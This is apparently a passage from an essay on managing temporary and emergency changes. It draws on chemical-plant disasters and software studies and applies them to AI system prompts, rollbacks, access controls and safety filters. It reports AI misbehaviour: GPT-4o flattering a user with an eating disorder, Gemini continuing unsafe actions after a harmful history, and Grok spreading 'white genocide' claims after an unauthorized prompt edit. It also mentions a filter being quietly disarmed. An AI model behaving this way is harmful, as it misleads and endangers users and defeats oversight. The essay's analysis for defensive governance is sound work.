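A rollback changes the answers that users get from then on, but a conversation that began under the faulty version still contains the faulty replies, and the restored model reads them before it answers. Rodríguez Salgado's neutral prompt gives some indication of the effect, because it gave models a harmful history without the sentence telling them to continue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 returned to safe behaviour in every scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose an unsafe action in 76% of scenarios, or 47% when the order of the options changed. If a model behaves as Gemini did, a company may need to end open conversations or clear an agent's history as well as restore the prompt.

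Published posts survive a rollback too. xAI had to delete Grok's offensive posts separately, as Wccftech reported, and by then other people had copied them. The bad instructions had been live for 16 hours, but their output affected a newer model days later. Users who asked Grok 4 for its surname were sometimes told it was "MechaHitler". The model had no surname, so it searched the web and found the joke about that name. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation, which adds that the company had edited the prompts again to stop this.

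Advice that a user has already followed is harder to correct because the company may not know who followed it. While the flattering GPT-4o was live, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked it for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. It replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Restoring the older model would not help a real patient who had already read that reply and stopped eating. OpenAI could search its records for such conversations and send those users a correction, but neither of its accounts of the incident mentions doing so.

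Reversing a change to an AI agent does not undo the work the agent has already done. For example, restoring an earlier prompt does not recall an email that the agent has sent. Any faulty code that Claude Code wrote between 16 and 20 April 2026 remained in customers' programs after Anthropic removed the length limit. Anthropic reset customers' usage limits as compensation, but this did not find or repair the code.

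### A prompt and a pipe

A company can restore the previous system prompt in minutes, without stopping the service. The bypass at Flixborough, by contrast, took about four days to build and could not have been replaced with a sound one in an afternoon.

But a dangerous pipe endangers only the people near it, and it takes several days to build, so others have time to see it and object, as a senior engineer did at ICI. No one will notice a new line in a prompt just by walking past, and an engineer can write one in the afternoon and have it in front of every user by the evening, including users in countries and languages the engineer never considered.

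The ease of restoring a prompt is therefore a good reason to allow quick edits only if the company also releases them in stages, monitors for the relevant faults and limits what the system can do in the meantime. An edit that could lead an agent to delete customers' files needs a full review before release, even if it is one line long and the old prompt can be restored immediately.

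## Whether end dates keep temporary changes temporary

An end date is the day by which a company must remove a temporary change, formally extend it, or make it permanent after a full review. US rules for chemical plants require a company to state how long it needs each change. The argument for a deadline is that removing a change takes effort, so without a deadline the change tends to stay. A deadline works only if somebody sets it, notices when it passes, decides what to do and does it, and companies have failed at each of these steps.

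### Temporary equipment that stayed

A safety bulletin from AIChE (2012) describes a plant where a filter on the inlet of a pump kept clogging, so operators needed to read the pressure in the control room as well as at the pump. To save time, staff attached an electronic sensor to the connection that already held a pressure gauge. The light tubing they used did not meet engineering standards, and nobody reviewed the change. The gauge sat at the end of the tubing and swung as the pump vibrated. About three years later the tubing ruptured. Combustible material at 360°C leaked and caught fire, and the fire destroyed the plant.

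By then the tubing had no purpose, because staff had cured the clogging and no longer needed the sensor. Nobody removed the tubing, perhaps because they had forgotten it. A six-month limit like Mosaic's would have prompted staff to decide whether to keep it about two and a half years before the fire. But companies normally set the limit during the change review, and this change was never reviewed. The case therefore supports full review at least as strongly as end dates, because a competent reviewer would probably have rejected the tubing on the first day.

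American refineries have also had trouble with time limits. OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2017), which draws on a special inspection programme that began in 2007, lists temporary changes among five areas where refineries broke the rules on change. Some refineries' procedures set no time limit for temporary changes, while others set one that the refinery did not keep to.

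It is less clear how common this was. *OSHA's Refinery & Chemical National Emphasis Programs* (Marshall, 2012), by an OSHA official, lists about 1,000 citations from the refinery inspections under the process safety standard, 92 of them for management of change. The paragraph on time limits is not among the twelve most-cited provisions, the last of which had 24 citations, so at most 24 citations, or about 2.4% of the total, concerned time limits. The true number of breaches may be higher, because inspectors worked partly from prepared lists of questions, and a refinery that had never reviewed a temporary change would have been cited for that instead. One refinery, for example, had welded a temporary patch over a hole in a pressure vessel without any change review.

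Inspectors also found that refineries had left many safety recommendations unresolved for more than five years, although the standard requires prompt action. Work that reduces a danger without adding to output is easy to put off, and removing a temporary change is usually that kind of work.

A company can meet every deadline for reviewing a temporary change and still never remove it. In the North Sea, the British regulator HSE has criticized several operators over temporary measures that had outlived their purpose. In 2011 staff put temporary mechanical plugs in damaged wells at Piper Bravo, according to the trade news site Energy Voice. Four later risk assessments identified the need for permanent plugs, but by February 2021 the operator, Repsol Sinopec Resources UK, still had no plan to repair four of the wells or plug them permanently. It had also not been checking regularly for leaks.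 The wells were for pumping water into the reservoir, and HSE said that the risk of an oil or gas leak from such a well depended on its details.

In 2017, the previous operator of the Armada platform took temporary measures for two caissons, large vertical pipes in the firefighting water system. Energy Voice reported that Harbour, the next operator, could not show that the measures would work beyond 2018, and that one of the caissons broke all the way round in 2020. HSE also found that another operator, CNR International, had increasingly relied over five years on "defined life repairs", which are good only for a stated period. Energy Voice reported that CNR had poor arrangements for inspecting these repairs on time.

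A second deadline does not necessarily help. The Press and Journal reported that in June 2022 the oil and gas company Perenco had 424 overdue repair orders. Each order had a second deadline, called a "max overdue date", and 237 safety-related orders had passed that too. These figures cover all kinds of repairs, so they are only indirect evidence about temporary ones. Regulators write notices about companies that break the rules, so these cases can't be used to work out how many end dates companies meet. HSE warned against inferring a wider problem in the North Sea from its notices to Repsol Sinopec.

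### Counting overdue changes

Mundy recommends that managers track how many temporary changes are in place and how many are past their due date. A database holds the dates, and a named person maintains it. His reason is that the original risk assessment covered only short-term use, so a plant that keeps a change past its date is running in a condition nobody has assessed.

The two numbers are more useful together. Suppose a plant has 40 temporary changes, of which 6, or 15%, are overdue. If a manager extends all six, the overdue share drops to zero, although nothing at the plant has changed. The total stays at 40, which should prompt someone to ask why it hasn't fallen. It would also help to record each change's original end date and number of extensions, because otherwise an extension erases the evidence of delay.

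Nuclear plants face stricter expectations. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, wants plants to limit how many temporary changes they have and how long each one lasts. Staff should report on these changes to the plant manager, typically every month, and use shutdowns to remove them. If a change outlasts its agreed period, somebody must justify keeping it and set a new limit.

The limit on the number of temporary changes addresses a risk that end dates do not. Ten changes may each be safe in an otherwise normal plant but unsafe together, even if none is overdue. The IAEA therefore asks reviewers of any new change to consider the temporary ones already in place. A system prompt with ten temporary lines has the same problem, since the effect of each line depends on the others.

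### How long stopgaps last in software

Figures on temporary changes are better for software than for plants because software engineers keep a dated record of every change. Programmers often mark a stopgap with a comment such as "TODO" or "FIXME", which researchers call self-admitted technical debt. The record includes the dates when someone added and deleted the comment.

*FIXME* (2022) summarizes a study by Maldonado and colleagues of 5,733 deletions of comments that marked code as a stopgap, in five large open-source projects. Depending on the project, programmers eventually deleted between 40.5% and 90.6% of these comments. The median time to deletion ranged from 18 to 173 days and the average from 82 to 613 days, according to *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software* (2026). The averages are higher because some comments stayed for years. Comments in scientific software lasted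 even longer, with a median of more than 278 days and an average of about 690. In *Evidence is All We Need* (2024), which followed individual blocks of code, 20% of the stopgaps that programmers resolved had lasted more than 1,000 days.

*Is Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tested?* (2026) reviews earlier research and notes that the person who deletes a comment is often the one who wrote it. A stopgap may therefore be less likely to be removed once its author changes jobs.

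In software built on language models, *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (2026) found that comments admitting a shortcut had a median life of 553 days. Programmers had removed about half of these comments overall but fewer than 5% of the earliest ones. According to the study, early shortcuts become part of the program's basic design and are then too hard to change.

Feature switches are a closer match to temporary changes in a plant. They let engineers turn part of a program on or off without releasing a new version. Engineers use a switch while a new feature is on trial and are supposed to delete it afterwards. Tërnava (2026), in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, traced the switches in two large open-source systems, covering more than eight years of Kubernetes, which runs programs across many computers, and five years of GitLab, a platform for software development.

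| Temporary measure | Median life | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stopgap comments in five open-source projects | 18 to 173 days, depending on the project | 41% to 91% |
| Stopgap comments in software built on language models | 553 days | 49% |
| Feature switches in GitLab | 185 days | 88% |
| Feature switches in Kubernetes | 734 days | 74% |

The medians for the five open-source projects look shorter because they cover only deleted comments, while the other medians also allow for comments and switches still in place. The share of switches removed for Kubernetes is probably too high, because its engineers twice alphabetized their list of switches and the count treated each moved line as a removal and an addition.

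A few switches had effectively become permanent. Eight in Kubernetes and 25 in GitLab had been in place longer than any switch engineers had removed from the same system. One in Kubernetes had been in its first trial stage since 2019.

The figures are only weak evidence that end dates help. Ordinary stopgap comments seldom carry a date, whereas engineers on both systems are expected to remove switches, and Kubernetes engineers sometimes note beside a switch the release in which they plan to remove it. The higher share removed in GitLab is consistent with such expectations working, but a switch is also easier to find and delete than a badly designed piece of code. A long-lived switch is not necessarily overdue either, since switches in Kubernetes pass through several planned stages of testing.

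The typical switch lasted about six releases in both systems, although Kubernetes releases a new version roughly every quarter and GitLab every month. Engineers seem to clean up old switches when they are preparing a release. A company might therefore do better to tie an end date to the next release or planned shutdown than to a calendar date.

### A workaround that hid a second fault

Removing a temporary change on time can itself cause a fault. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three infrastructure faults that Anthropic had in August and September 2025. One of them, a compiler fault, appeared when engineers removed a workaround that had been in place since December 2024.

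Claude writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. The model gives every possible next token a probability. The software keeps the most likely tokens, typically until their probabilities add up to 99% or 99.9%, and picks one of them at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software should always pick the most likely token.

In December 2024, Anthropic found that the software occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the fault to rounding. The model calculated probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the chips handle 32-bit numbers, which are more precise. To save time, the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits and left others at 16.

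In an invented example of how this can go wrong, the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.4011 and 0.4004. The first is higher in 32-bit arithmetic, but 16-bit arithmetic rounds both to the same value, about 0.4004. If one step looks for a token with a probability of 0.4011 and another has stored only the rounded values, the search finds no match and the most likely token drops out.

In late August 2025 the engineers rewrote the code that picks tokens so that the steps would agree. They believed this fixed the cause of the December fault, so they also removed the workaround.

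But the software had a second fault. Sorting all the possible tokens by probability is slow because each model runs on tens of chips, so the software used a faster, approximate method to find the most likely ones. Anthropic had accepted that this method might make mistakes among the least likely tokens, where they would hardly matter. When the chips handled certain numbers of requests together, however, the method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The workaround had hidden this fault. Without the workaround, the smaller model Claude Haiku 3.5 began to give worse answers, and Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 probably did too for some requests.

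The fault was hard to diagnose because the same request could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It then switched to the exact method, which reduced speed only slightly.

The engineers had a sensible reason to remove the workaround, since they had fixed the problem it was meant to solve. But a temporary measure can also protect against faults that nobody knew about when it was added, so removing it is a change to the system that needs its own review. AIChE gives the same advice for plants, where the tubing or valve that staff remove may have become part of how the equipment works.

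Anthropic could have released the new code first and removed the workaround a few weeks later. The second fault would still have appeared, but its timing would have pointed to the removal. Testing the approximate method against an exact sort, with many numbers of requests, might have caught the fault before any user did.

An end date alone would have made things worse. If the workaround had expired automatically in June 2025, the rounding fault would have returned and the hidden fault would have appeared with it, quite possibly in a week when nobody was working on that code.

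### What a date cannot do

The Flixborough bypass went into service on 1 April 1974 and failed on 1 June, 61 days later. A 90-day limit, like the one that nuclear plants apply to some maintenance alterations, would not have expired for another 29 days. A 60-day limit might have saved the plant, but only by luck. To choose a safe limit, Nypro would have had to calculate how strong the bypass was, and that calculation would have shown that it was unfit to run for even a day.

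An end date limits how long people face a danger but does nothing about how great the danger is each day. Suppose that a temporary pipe has a chance p of failing on any one day. Its chance of failing within n days is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1 in 1,000, the chance of a major fire is about 67% over three years and about 9% over 90 days. The deadline removes most of the risk, but no plant manager would knowingly accept a 9% chance of a major fire, so the pipe also needs a design that makes p much smaller. For parts that wear out, such as tubing on a vibrating pump, p rises with age, and a deadline helps more than this calculation suggests.

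Wear also makes routine extensions dangerous. Each month of vibration probably brought the tubing in AIChE's case closer to breaking, yet when a temporary change has given no trouble for six months, a second extension seems a smaller decision than the first. A temporary safety filter does not wear out, but the model behind it and the questions people ask may both change, so a test from March is weak evidence that the filter still works in September.

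Sometimes a temporary change should stay until an event that nobody can date in advance. Programmers write comments to mark code that should be removed once something else has happened, such as another team fixing a bug. *Automated Identification of On-hold Self-admitted Technical Debt* (2020) calls these comments "on-hold". An event suits the purpose of a workaround better than a date does, but people may not notice when it happens. At AIChE's plant the event was the end of the clogging, and nobody connected it with the tubing. A company can name the event and also set a date for checking whether it has happened.

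### Reminders, automatic removal and senior approval

A company can arrange for several different things to happen on the end date:

| Design | What happens on the date | When it is suitable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | The change stays, and its owner gets a message | The change does little harm if it stays too long | The owner ignores the message or has left |
| Automatic removal | Software takes the change out | The change adds risk, and life without it is safe | It can remove a protection or expose a hidden fault |
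| Senior approval | The change may stay only if someone more senior than the last approver agrees | Both keeping and removing the change carry serious risks | The approver signs without looking |

None of the studies above compares these designs directly, so the best way to judge a design is by what would happen if its end date passed and nobody did anything.

Reminders take little effort and cannot break anything. They are enough for a workaround like OpenAI's instruction to Codex not to mention goblins, which harms nobody if it stays a year too long. They are too weak for anything dangerous. The four risk assessments at Piper Bravo were in effect reminders, and the temporary plugs still stayed in place. A reminder also has to reach someone who is still responsible for the change, so a company should give each temporary change a new owner when the old one leaves.

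Automatic removal works best for extra permissions. If an engineer lets an AI agent delete files during a weekend clean-up, the permission can expire on Monday morning. If the work is unfinished, the agent stops and the engineer requests permission again, which delays the work by an hour or two. Automatic removal would be dangerous for the painkiller filter described earlier, unless the company had a safe fallback ready. Staff should also test the system without the change before any automatic removal, since Anthropic's case shows that problems other than the original one may appear. Automatic removal is rarely possible in a plant, because someone has to take out a pipe by hand. The nearest equivalent is a rule that the equipment must stop running after the end date, as an aircraft must stop flying when its repair deadline passes.

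Extensions become harder to get if each one needs approval from someone more senior than the last. A manager who has to ask the site director for a third extension may prefer to pay for the permanent repair. Under such a rule, someone who controlled the budget at Piper Bravo might have had to consider the question well before the tenth year. But senior managers may lack the expertise to judge whether a change is safe, as those at Flixborough did, so each request should come with a fresh inspection by a specialist who can. The company also needs to decide in advance what will stop if the approver refuses or does not answer.

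Directors may also receive too many requests to review carefully. If a plant has 40 temporary changes and a three-month limit, its director would have to make 40 × 4 = 160 decisions a year, or about three a week, and few directors would study each one. Some software teams require engineers to remove an old switch before they add a new one. Tërnava recommends this "one-in-one-out" rule once switches start to pile up quickly. A plant could apply the same rule to temporary pipes and plugs, with an exception for emergencies, so that the director receives few enough requests to read them.

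## Whether review after the change is good enough

Kletz's rules for ICI allowed a start-up team to modify a plant at night if it had to, but required someone to check the work the next morning. He thought a member of the plant's design team would often be a good person to do this, because designers know why the plant is laid out as it is. At one works, the air supply for breathing masks branched off the top of a compressed-air main. When workers later replaced the main, they moved the branch to the bottom because everyone had forgotten why it was at the top. Water got into the air supply, and a man wearing a mask inside a vessel got a faceful of it.

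Reviewers who check a change after it is made can catch a fault before it does harm, decide whether the change stays, and help the organization do better next time. Catching a fault in time is the hardest of these, and sometimes impossible. In another of Kletz's cases, a start-up team closed an extra valve that it had asked for during construction. This exposed a heat exchanger designed for 50 psi to the full upstream pressure. The exchanger burst at 400 psi and caused a major fire. If a team fitted such a valve at midnight and closed it at 4 am, a review at 9 am would be too late.

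Other faults develop slowly. The nitrates in Nypro's cooling water took time to crack the reactor, so a review some days after the spraying began might still have saved the reactor. Mundy doubts that just any reviewer would have spotted the danger, and suggests that spotting it may have taken both a chemist who understood the water and an engineer who understood corrosion.

Deciding whether to keep a change, and learning from it, can wait longer. OpenAI's review of the update that made GPT-4o flatter users came too late to help people who had already followed the model's advice, but it led the company to promise better tests.

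### When acting first does less harm

A simple model, with invented numbers, helps to show when a fix can go in before its review. Suppose that a good fix removes a problem completely, and let

- u be the harm per hour of leaving the problem alone;
- f be the harm per hour of a faulty fix;
- p be the chance that the fix is faulty;
- D be the number of hours a review takes;
- c be the share of faults that the review catches;
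- K be any one-off, irreversible harm that a faulty fix does as soon as it goes in.

If the company reviews first, the problem continues for D hours, and a fraction 1 − c of faulty fixes still gets through. If it acts first, any faulty fix does harm until the review ends. The expected harm is

review first: uD + p(1 − c)K

act first: pfD + pK.

Faults that the review misses go on doing hourly harm afterwards on either route, so that part cancels out. Acting first is therefore better when

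uD > pfD + pcK.

With u = 10, f = 50, p = 0.1, D = 24 and c = 0.8, the left side is 240. If a faulty fix does no irreversible harm, K is 0 and the right side is 120, so the company should act first. If K is 5,000, the right side is 520 and the company should review first. The two sides are equal when K is 1,500.

At Flixborough, u was zero for safety because the plant had already shut down, so even a small chance of an explosion was enough to require review before the change. By luck, the bypass held for two months, so a competent check the morning after the restart would still have been in time.

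In the model, with K at 5,000, acting first becomes the better choice once a review takes more than 80 hours, because the original problem does so much harm in the meantime. A company whose reviews take that long should speed them up or switch off the affected part while it waits.

It can also split the review. Suppose that a one-hour check catches 60% of faults, and that the company then puts the fix in while the full review continues. With K at 5,000, the problem does 10 units of harm in the first hour. In 6% of cases the check stops a faulty fix, and the problem continues for the other 23 hours. In 4% of cases a faulty fix goes in:

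10 + 0.06 × 10 × 23 + 0.04 × (50 × 23 + 5,000) ≈ 270.

That is less than the 340 from waiting for the full review and much less than the 620 from acting at once. But if the check caught only 40% of faults, the total would be about 388, and waiting would be better.

### How many faults does a review prevent?

The answer matters because the case for waiting depends on c. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) studied four releases of three open-source systems: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which are used mainly for graphics and image analysis. For each directory of code, the researchers compared the share of changes that had been reviewed with the number of defects fixed in the six months after release. They allowed for other likely causes, such as earlier defects and the number of occasional contributors.

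More review was associated with fewer defects in all four releases, but the association was statistically significant in only two. For Qt 5.0, the model predicted at least one defect in a typical directory if less than 60% of its changes had been reviewed, and at least two if less than 6% had been. These predictions are exaggerated because the researchers rounded every fraction of a defect up to a whole defect.

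In the raw counts for Qt 5.0, about 18% of fully reviewed directories had a defect after release, compared with 23% of the others. The gap was wider in Qt 5.1, at 11% and 35%. The quality of review seemed to matter too. Among fully reviewed directories in Qt 5.0, the model predicted five extra defects where authors alone had approved at least 84% of the changes.

Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated the analysis on the same Qt data and could not confirm its result. The apparent effect of review depended heavily on which other variables they included, and models without review measures predicted defects as well or better. They found the same for Google's Chrome browser. Earlier defects, the size of the code and its authorship were more reliable predictors. McIntosh, whom they consulted, thought that review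 measures were unlikely to explain more than these traditional ones.

Krutauz and colleagues also found that changes nobody had discussed tended to be in files with many earlier defects. Such files may therefore get both poor reviews and new defects without one causing the other.

This does not show that review is useless, because programmers had reviewed about 98% of the changes in Qt 5.0, which left little unreviewed code for comparison. But it is a reason not to assume that every review catches 80% of faults. If the review is poor and c is only 0.2 in the example with K at 5,000, the right side falls to 220 and acting first becomes slightly better than waiting.

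### Reviewing code before and after it goes in

Rigby, German and colleagues (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, studied years of email archives from six large projects. For four of the projects, they could compare reviews done before a change was committed (added to the project's shared code) with reviews of changes that trusted programmers had already committed.

The later reviews were quick. Half of the first responses came within two to four hours, depending on the project, and three-quarters within 13 hours. Reviewers raised only 2% to 3% of issues more than a week after the commit. But only 3% to 8% of commits drew any response. By custom, people on these mailing lists don't reply unless they have something to add, so silence could mean that a reviewer found nothing wrong or that nobody looked.

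One Apache programmer feared that reviewing code after it was committed would turn into "commit-then-whatever". Rigby and colleagues found some evidence against this, because on three of the projects the number of these reviews rose and fell with the number of commits. But the system depended on a few dedicated people. At Apache, the most active 5% of reviewers took part in 72% of the reviews done after commit.

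Reviews done after a change was committed raised fewer issues than earlier reviews on every project. After allowing for the size of the change, the number of reviewers and people's experience, the estimated difference was a little over 20% at KDE and about 37% at FreeBSD. Reviewers may check less carefully once a change is in place, or trusted programmers may commit before review only when they are sure of their work. The study cannot separate these explanations, and it counted a reviewer's question as an issue even if the code turned out to be fine.

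Even a modest drop in review quality can cancel the benefit of acting first. Suppose that in the example with K at zero, a later review catches 60% of faults where an earlier one would have caught 80%. An extra 2% of fixes then stay faulty, which adds an average of 0.02 × 50 = 1 unit of harm per hour. Acting first began with an advantage of 120 units, so it becomes the worse choice if the missed faults go unnoticed for more than five days.

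*Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) reports that most projects have since gone back to reviewing before the commit, although programmers often complain about waiting hours or days for approval of a one-line change. In *Comparing pre‐commit reviews and post‐commit reviews using process simulation*, Baum, Kortum and colleagues (2017) concluded from a computer simulation that the better choice depends on the team and that there is often no practical difference. Tobias B., apparently Baum himself, acknowledged in a programmers' forum post, *Review before or after code commit, which is better?* (2016), that they had checked the model against real data only to a very limited degree. They had no measurements from a real project for many of its inputs.

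These results apply only partly to live AI systems. A commit to an open-source project usually reaches most users in a later release, so a review the next day is still early for them, but a new line in a chatbot's system prompt may reach every user within minutes. However, someone who reviews the prompt the next morning can read what the chatbot wrote overnight, which is valuable because the effect of a prompt edit is hard to predict from its wording. An AI company therefore has good reason both to test the edit briefly before release and to examine real conversations soon afterwards.

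### How often emergency fixes need another fix

Hassan (2018) looked for emergency updates among 44,113 updates to popular Android apps, over about a year from November 2013. Developers rarely label an update as an emergency, so Hassan inferred it from the timing:

emergency ratio = days the previous update lasted ÷ median days that the app's updates last.

Hassan divided the time each update lasted by the typical time for that app's updates, and classified the 1,000 updates with the lowest ratios, all 0.05 or less, as emergencies. For example, one app's updates typically lasted 124 days, but its developers replaced one after a day, a ratio of about 0.008.

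Only 40 of the 1,000 emergency updates (4%) were followed by another emergency update. On average, an emergency update stayed in place 2.4 times as long as the app's other updates typically did. One of the 40 was for a horoscope app. Its developers released an update on 30 March 2014 and an emergency update the next day, but forgot to add permissions that the new code needed, so they had to release a third version on 1 April.

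Hassan concluded that users could install emergency updates without worrying that another would soon follow. That is reasonable advice, but 4% is not especially low. Only about 2.3% of all updates in the study were followed by an emergency one (1,000 ÷ 44,113), so a hasty fix may have been more likely than an ordinary update to need urgent repair. The true share of faulty fixes is probably above 4%, because developers may have missed some faults and corrected others in their next ordinary release.

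The study does not record which updates were reviewed before release, so it cannot show how many bad fixes a review would have stopped. Also, not every emergency endangered users. Some updates fixed faults that would have stopped the app from showing advertisements, and users might have preferred to leave those faults unfixed.

For an AI system, 4% is probably too low for p. A missing permission is usually obvious as soon as somebody uses the feature, but a prompt edit can make a chatbot give worse advice on one subject without causing an error message.

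### Getting a late review done properly

A person who reviews a change after release knows that it seems to work. This is evidence in its favour, but often weak evidence. Suppose that a fix has a 10% chance of being faulty, and that a faulty one would cause visible trouble on the first night three times in ten. After a quiet night, the chance that it is faulty is

0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7%.

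The reviewer should be almost as suspicious of a change already made as of one still being proposed, though this may not feel necessary. The reviewer can correct for this by asking whether the company would approve the change today if it were not already in place.

Rejecting a change after release may also take away something customers like or bring back the original problem, rather than just delay a proposal. Anthropic took about a month to reverse its lower reasoning setting, partly for this reason. Once a change is live, nobody is waiting for the review, and the engineer who wanted the change has no reason to chase the reviewer and has probably started on something else.

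A deadline helps if the review must be finished by then and if it is short enough given how quickly the change could do harm. Mundy describes companies that make emergency changes by a streamlined process and assess them more fully "at the first opportunity". At a plant without full engineering support at weekends, the first opportunity could easily be Monday. On the Saturday of the Flixborough explosion, staff were short of nitrogen and departed from the start-up procedure. Nobody knows whether this contributed to the disaster, but a review on Monday would have come after the plant was destroyed. When a change could do serious harm within hours, the company needs somebody competent on duty to check it before it takes effect.

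The reviewer should also be independent of the person who made the change. The Qt results on self-approval support this, subject to the doubts already mentioned. But an independent reviewer may know less about the system. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review (2021)* cites research in which defects after release were more likely when reviewers had less experience or knew the project less well. Kletz's choice of a member of the design team is a good compromise between independence and knowledge.

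Even a good reviewer needs a record of what changed. After several accidents at ICI, investigators could not find out who had made the modifications or when. Kletz joked that "a mythical E shift" had made them, because apparently none of the four shifts, A to D, had done so.

Once a change is live, nobody is waiting for its review, and automatic reversal addresses this problem. Under one form of review at Apache and Subversion, a programmer posts a proposed change and asks for comments by a certain time, and silence counts as approval. A company can do the opposite for urgent changes that are already live, and have software remove any change whose review isn't completed by the deadline. The engineer who wants to keep the change then has a reason to find a reviewer. This argument is based on incentives rather than measured results. The rule also needs the same safe fallback as automatic removal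 on an end date.

Even a prompt review can miss something, so Kletz wanted plants to repeat their whole review of relief valves about a year after start-up. Such a review at ICI's new plant found twelve lapses. One was a vessel with two inlet pipes, whose relief valve could handle the flow from only one. The staff were so impressed that they decided to repeat the review a year later.

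## Whether access controls stop unauthorized changes

Nobody can review a change they don't know about, and someone who skips approval often leaves no record. Companies therefore also use access controls, the software settings and physical locks that determine who can alter a system. These work well against a careless employee or a stolen password, but much less well against the people who run the company, because they can change the controls.

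### Two edits to Grok

In February 2025, days after xAI released its Grok 3 model, users of X found an instruction in the chatbot's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, thinking it would help. Babuschkin said that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk had not been involved. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

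One employee, acting alone, was able to add the line to a live chatbot's prompt, and it was already affecting answers when users noticed. Open prompts did help xAI find the line, and Babuschkin thought the episode showed the system "working as it should" because users could read the prompt and complain. There is still good reason to require a second person's approval when new employees have not yet absorbed a company's culture.

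The next edit, which did more damage, came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone changed the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. According to Newsday (2025), people who asked about video games, baseball or the renaming of a streaming service got replies about violence against white farmers in South Africa. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply on the same subject. Because the replies made nearly identical points, Golbeck concluded that someone had written the answer into Grok's instructions and made it come up far more often than intended.

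Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that these replies stopped within a few hours and that someone deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on Thursday it blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and it said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompts. VentureBeat quotes the company's three promises:

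- to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change;
- to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review;
- to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems miss.

xAI did not name the person, publish the edit or explain how it got past review. Nor did the company say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Grok itself told users that its prompt asked it to accept "white genocide" as real, but chatbots often invent such details. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that xAI later blamed the same edit for a reply in which Grok doubted that six million Jews died in the Holocaust. An instruction about South Africa would not obviously produce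 that reply. The edit may have been broader than xAI described, but outsiders cannot tell without its text.

The missing explanation makes it hard to judge xAI's remedy. If review was only a written rule, an engineer could have skipped it by editing the live prompt, and xAI needed software to block such edits. If the software already required approval, then someone could override it or had used an approver's login, and xAI needed to remove that override or protect that login. Its promise of "additional checks and measures" could cover either case.

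Only that promise was meant to prevent a bad edit. The other two were meant to detect one after it went live. Their value depends on whether xAI published its prompts in full and kept them current, and on how fast the monitoring team acted. In July, xAI still took about 16 hours to switch off Grok's replies after its own faulty update.

### What each control does

A company can write separation of duties into a policy or have software enforce it. If software enforces it, engineers keep the prompt in a shared store that blocks any change until a second person approves it, and the live chatbot loads its prompt only from there. An engineer who can also log in to the server and edit the prompt directly can still change it without approval.

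With this control, the employee who made the February change would have needed a colleague's agreement. The colleague might well have questioned telling the chatbot to ignore sources critical of Musk, who had advertised it as "maximally truth-seeking". In May, nobody could have made the 3:15 a.m. edit without an accomplice, a second login or the power to switch the control off.

Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) had a similar control at its plants. *E Shift Jobs*, a 1979 ICI safety newsletter, tells maintenance departments to refuse any modification that nobody has specified in detail. A supervisor who wanted an unapproved branch on a pipe would then have to persuade the fitters as well.

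**Short-lived permissions** limit when people can make changes. Engineers have no permanent power to edit the prompt. They request it for a particular task, and it expires after, say, two hours. Suppose that 50 engineers have permanent access. A month has about 730 hours, so there are

50 × 730 = 36,500 hours

of access in which a thief could misuse somebody's login. If each engineer needs one two-hour session a month, the total falls to 100 hours, a cut of 99.7%. A thief could still request a session with the stolen login, so someone who knows what the engineer is working on should approve the request. Short sessions would probably not have stopped the February edit, because an employee whose job included editing prompts could have obtained one.

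Break-glass access, named after fire alarms behind glass, lets an engineer skip approval in an emergency, but the software records every step, alerts other people at once and opens a review. These measures do not prevent a bad edit, but they can shorten the time it stays live. In May 2025, an alert containing the new text could have reached a manager at 3:16 a.m., before most Americans were awake. It would have helped only if that manager had the power to reverse the edit and was willing to do so.

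A log that names who made each change helps investigators and may deter people who would rather not explain themselves. The 1979 newsletter repeated Kletz's joke about the "mythical E shift" and added that this shift works only nights and weekends, so nobody ever sees it. The four real shifts had forgotten jobs they had done because ICI had no proper system for authorizing and recording them, and the newsletter did not accuse anyone of lying.

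One of these jobs closely resembled a change to an AI safety filter. An electrical control unit at ICI had a constant supply of nitrogen to keep out flammable vapour. A pressure switch was supposed to cut the power if the supply failed, but someone had set it to zero, so it could never do so, and a cover hid the setting from the other operators. The nitrogen became contaminated with acetone, and then the supply failed and air got in. When a man turned on the power, the mixture exploded and blew out the panels in front of his legs. The newsletter suggests that someone had disarmed the switch because it is hard to keep a large cabinet under pressure.

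An engineer tired of false alarms can do the same to a safety filter by setting its threshold so high that it blocks nothing. The filter still runs, and users notice nothing until a harmful reply gets through. ICI wanted written authorization for such changes and a clear display of every setting. An AI company could show the whole team each filter's current threshold and the name of the person who last changed it.

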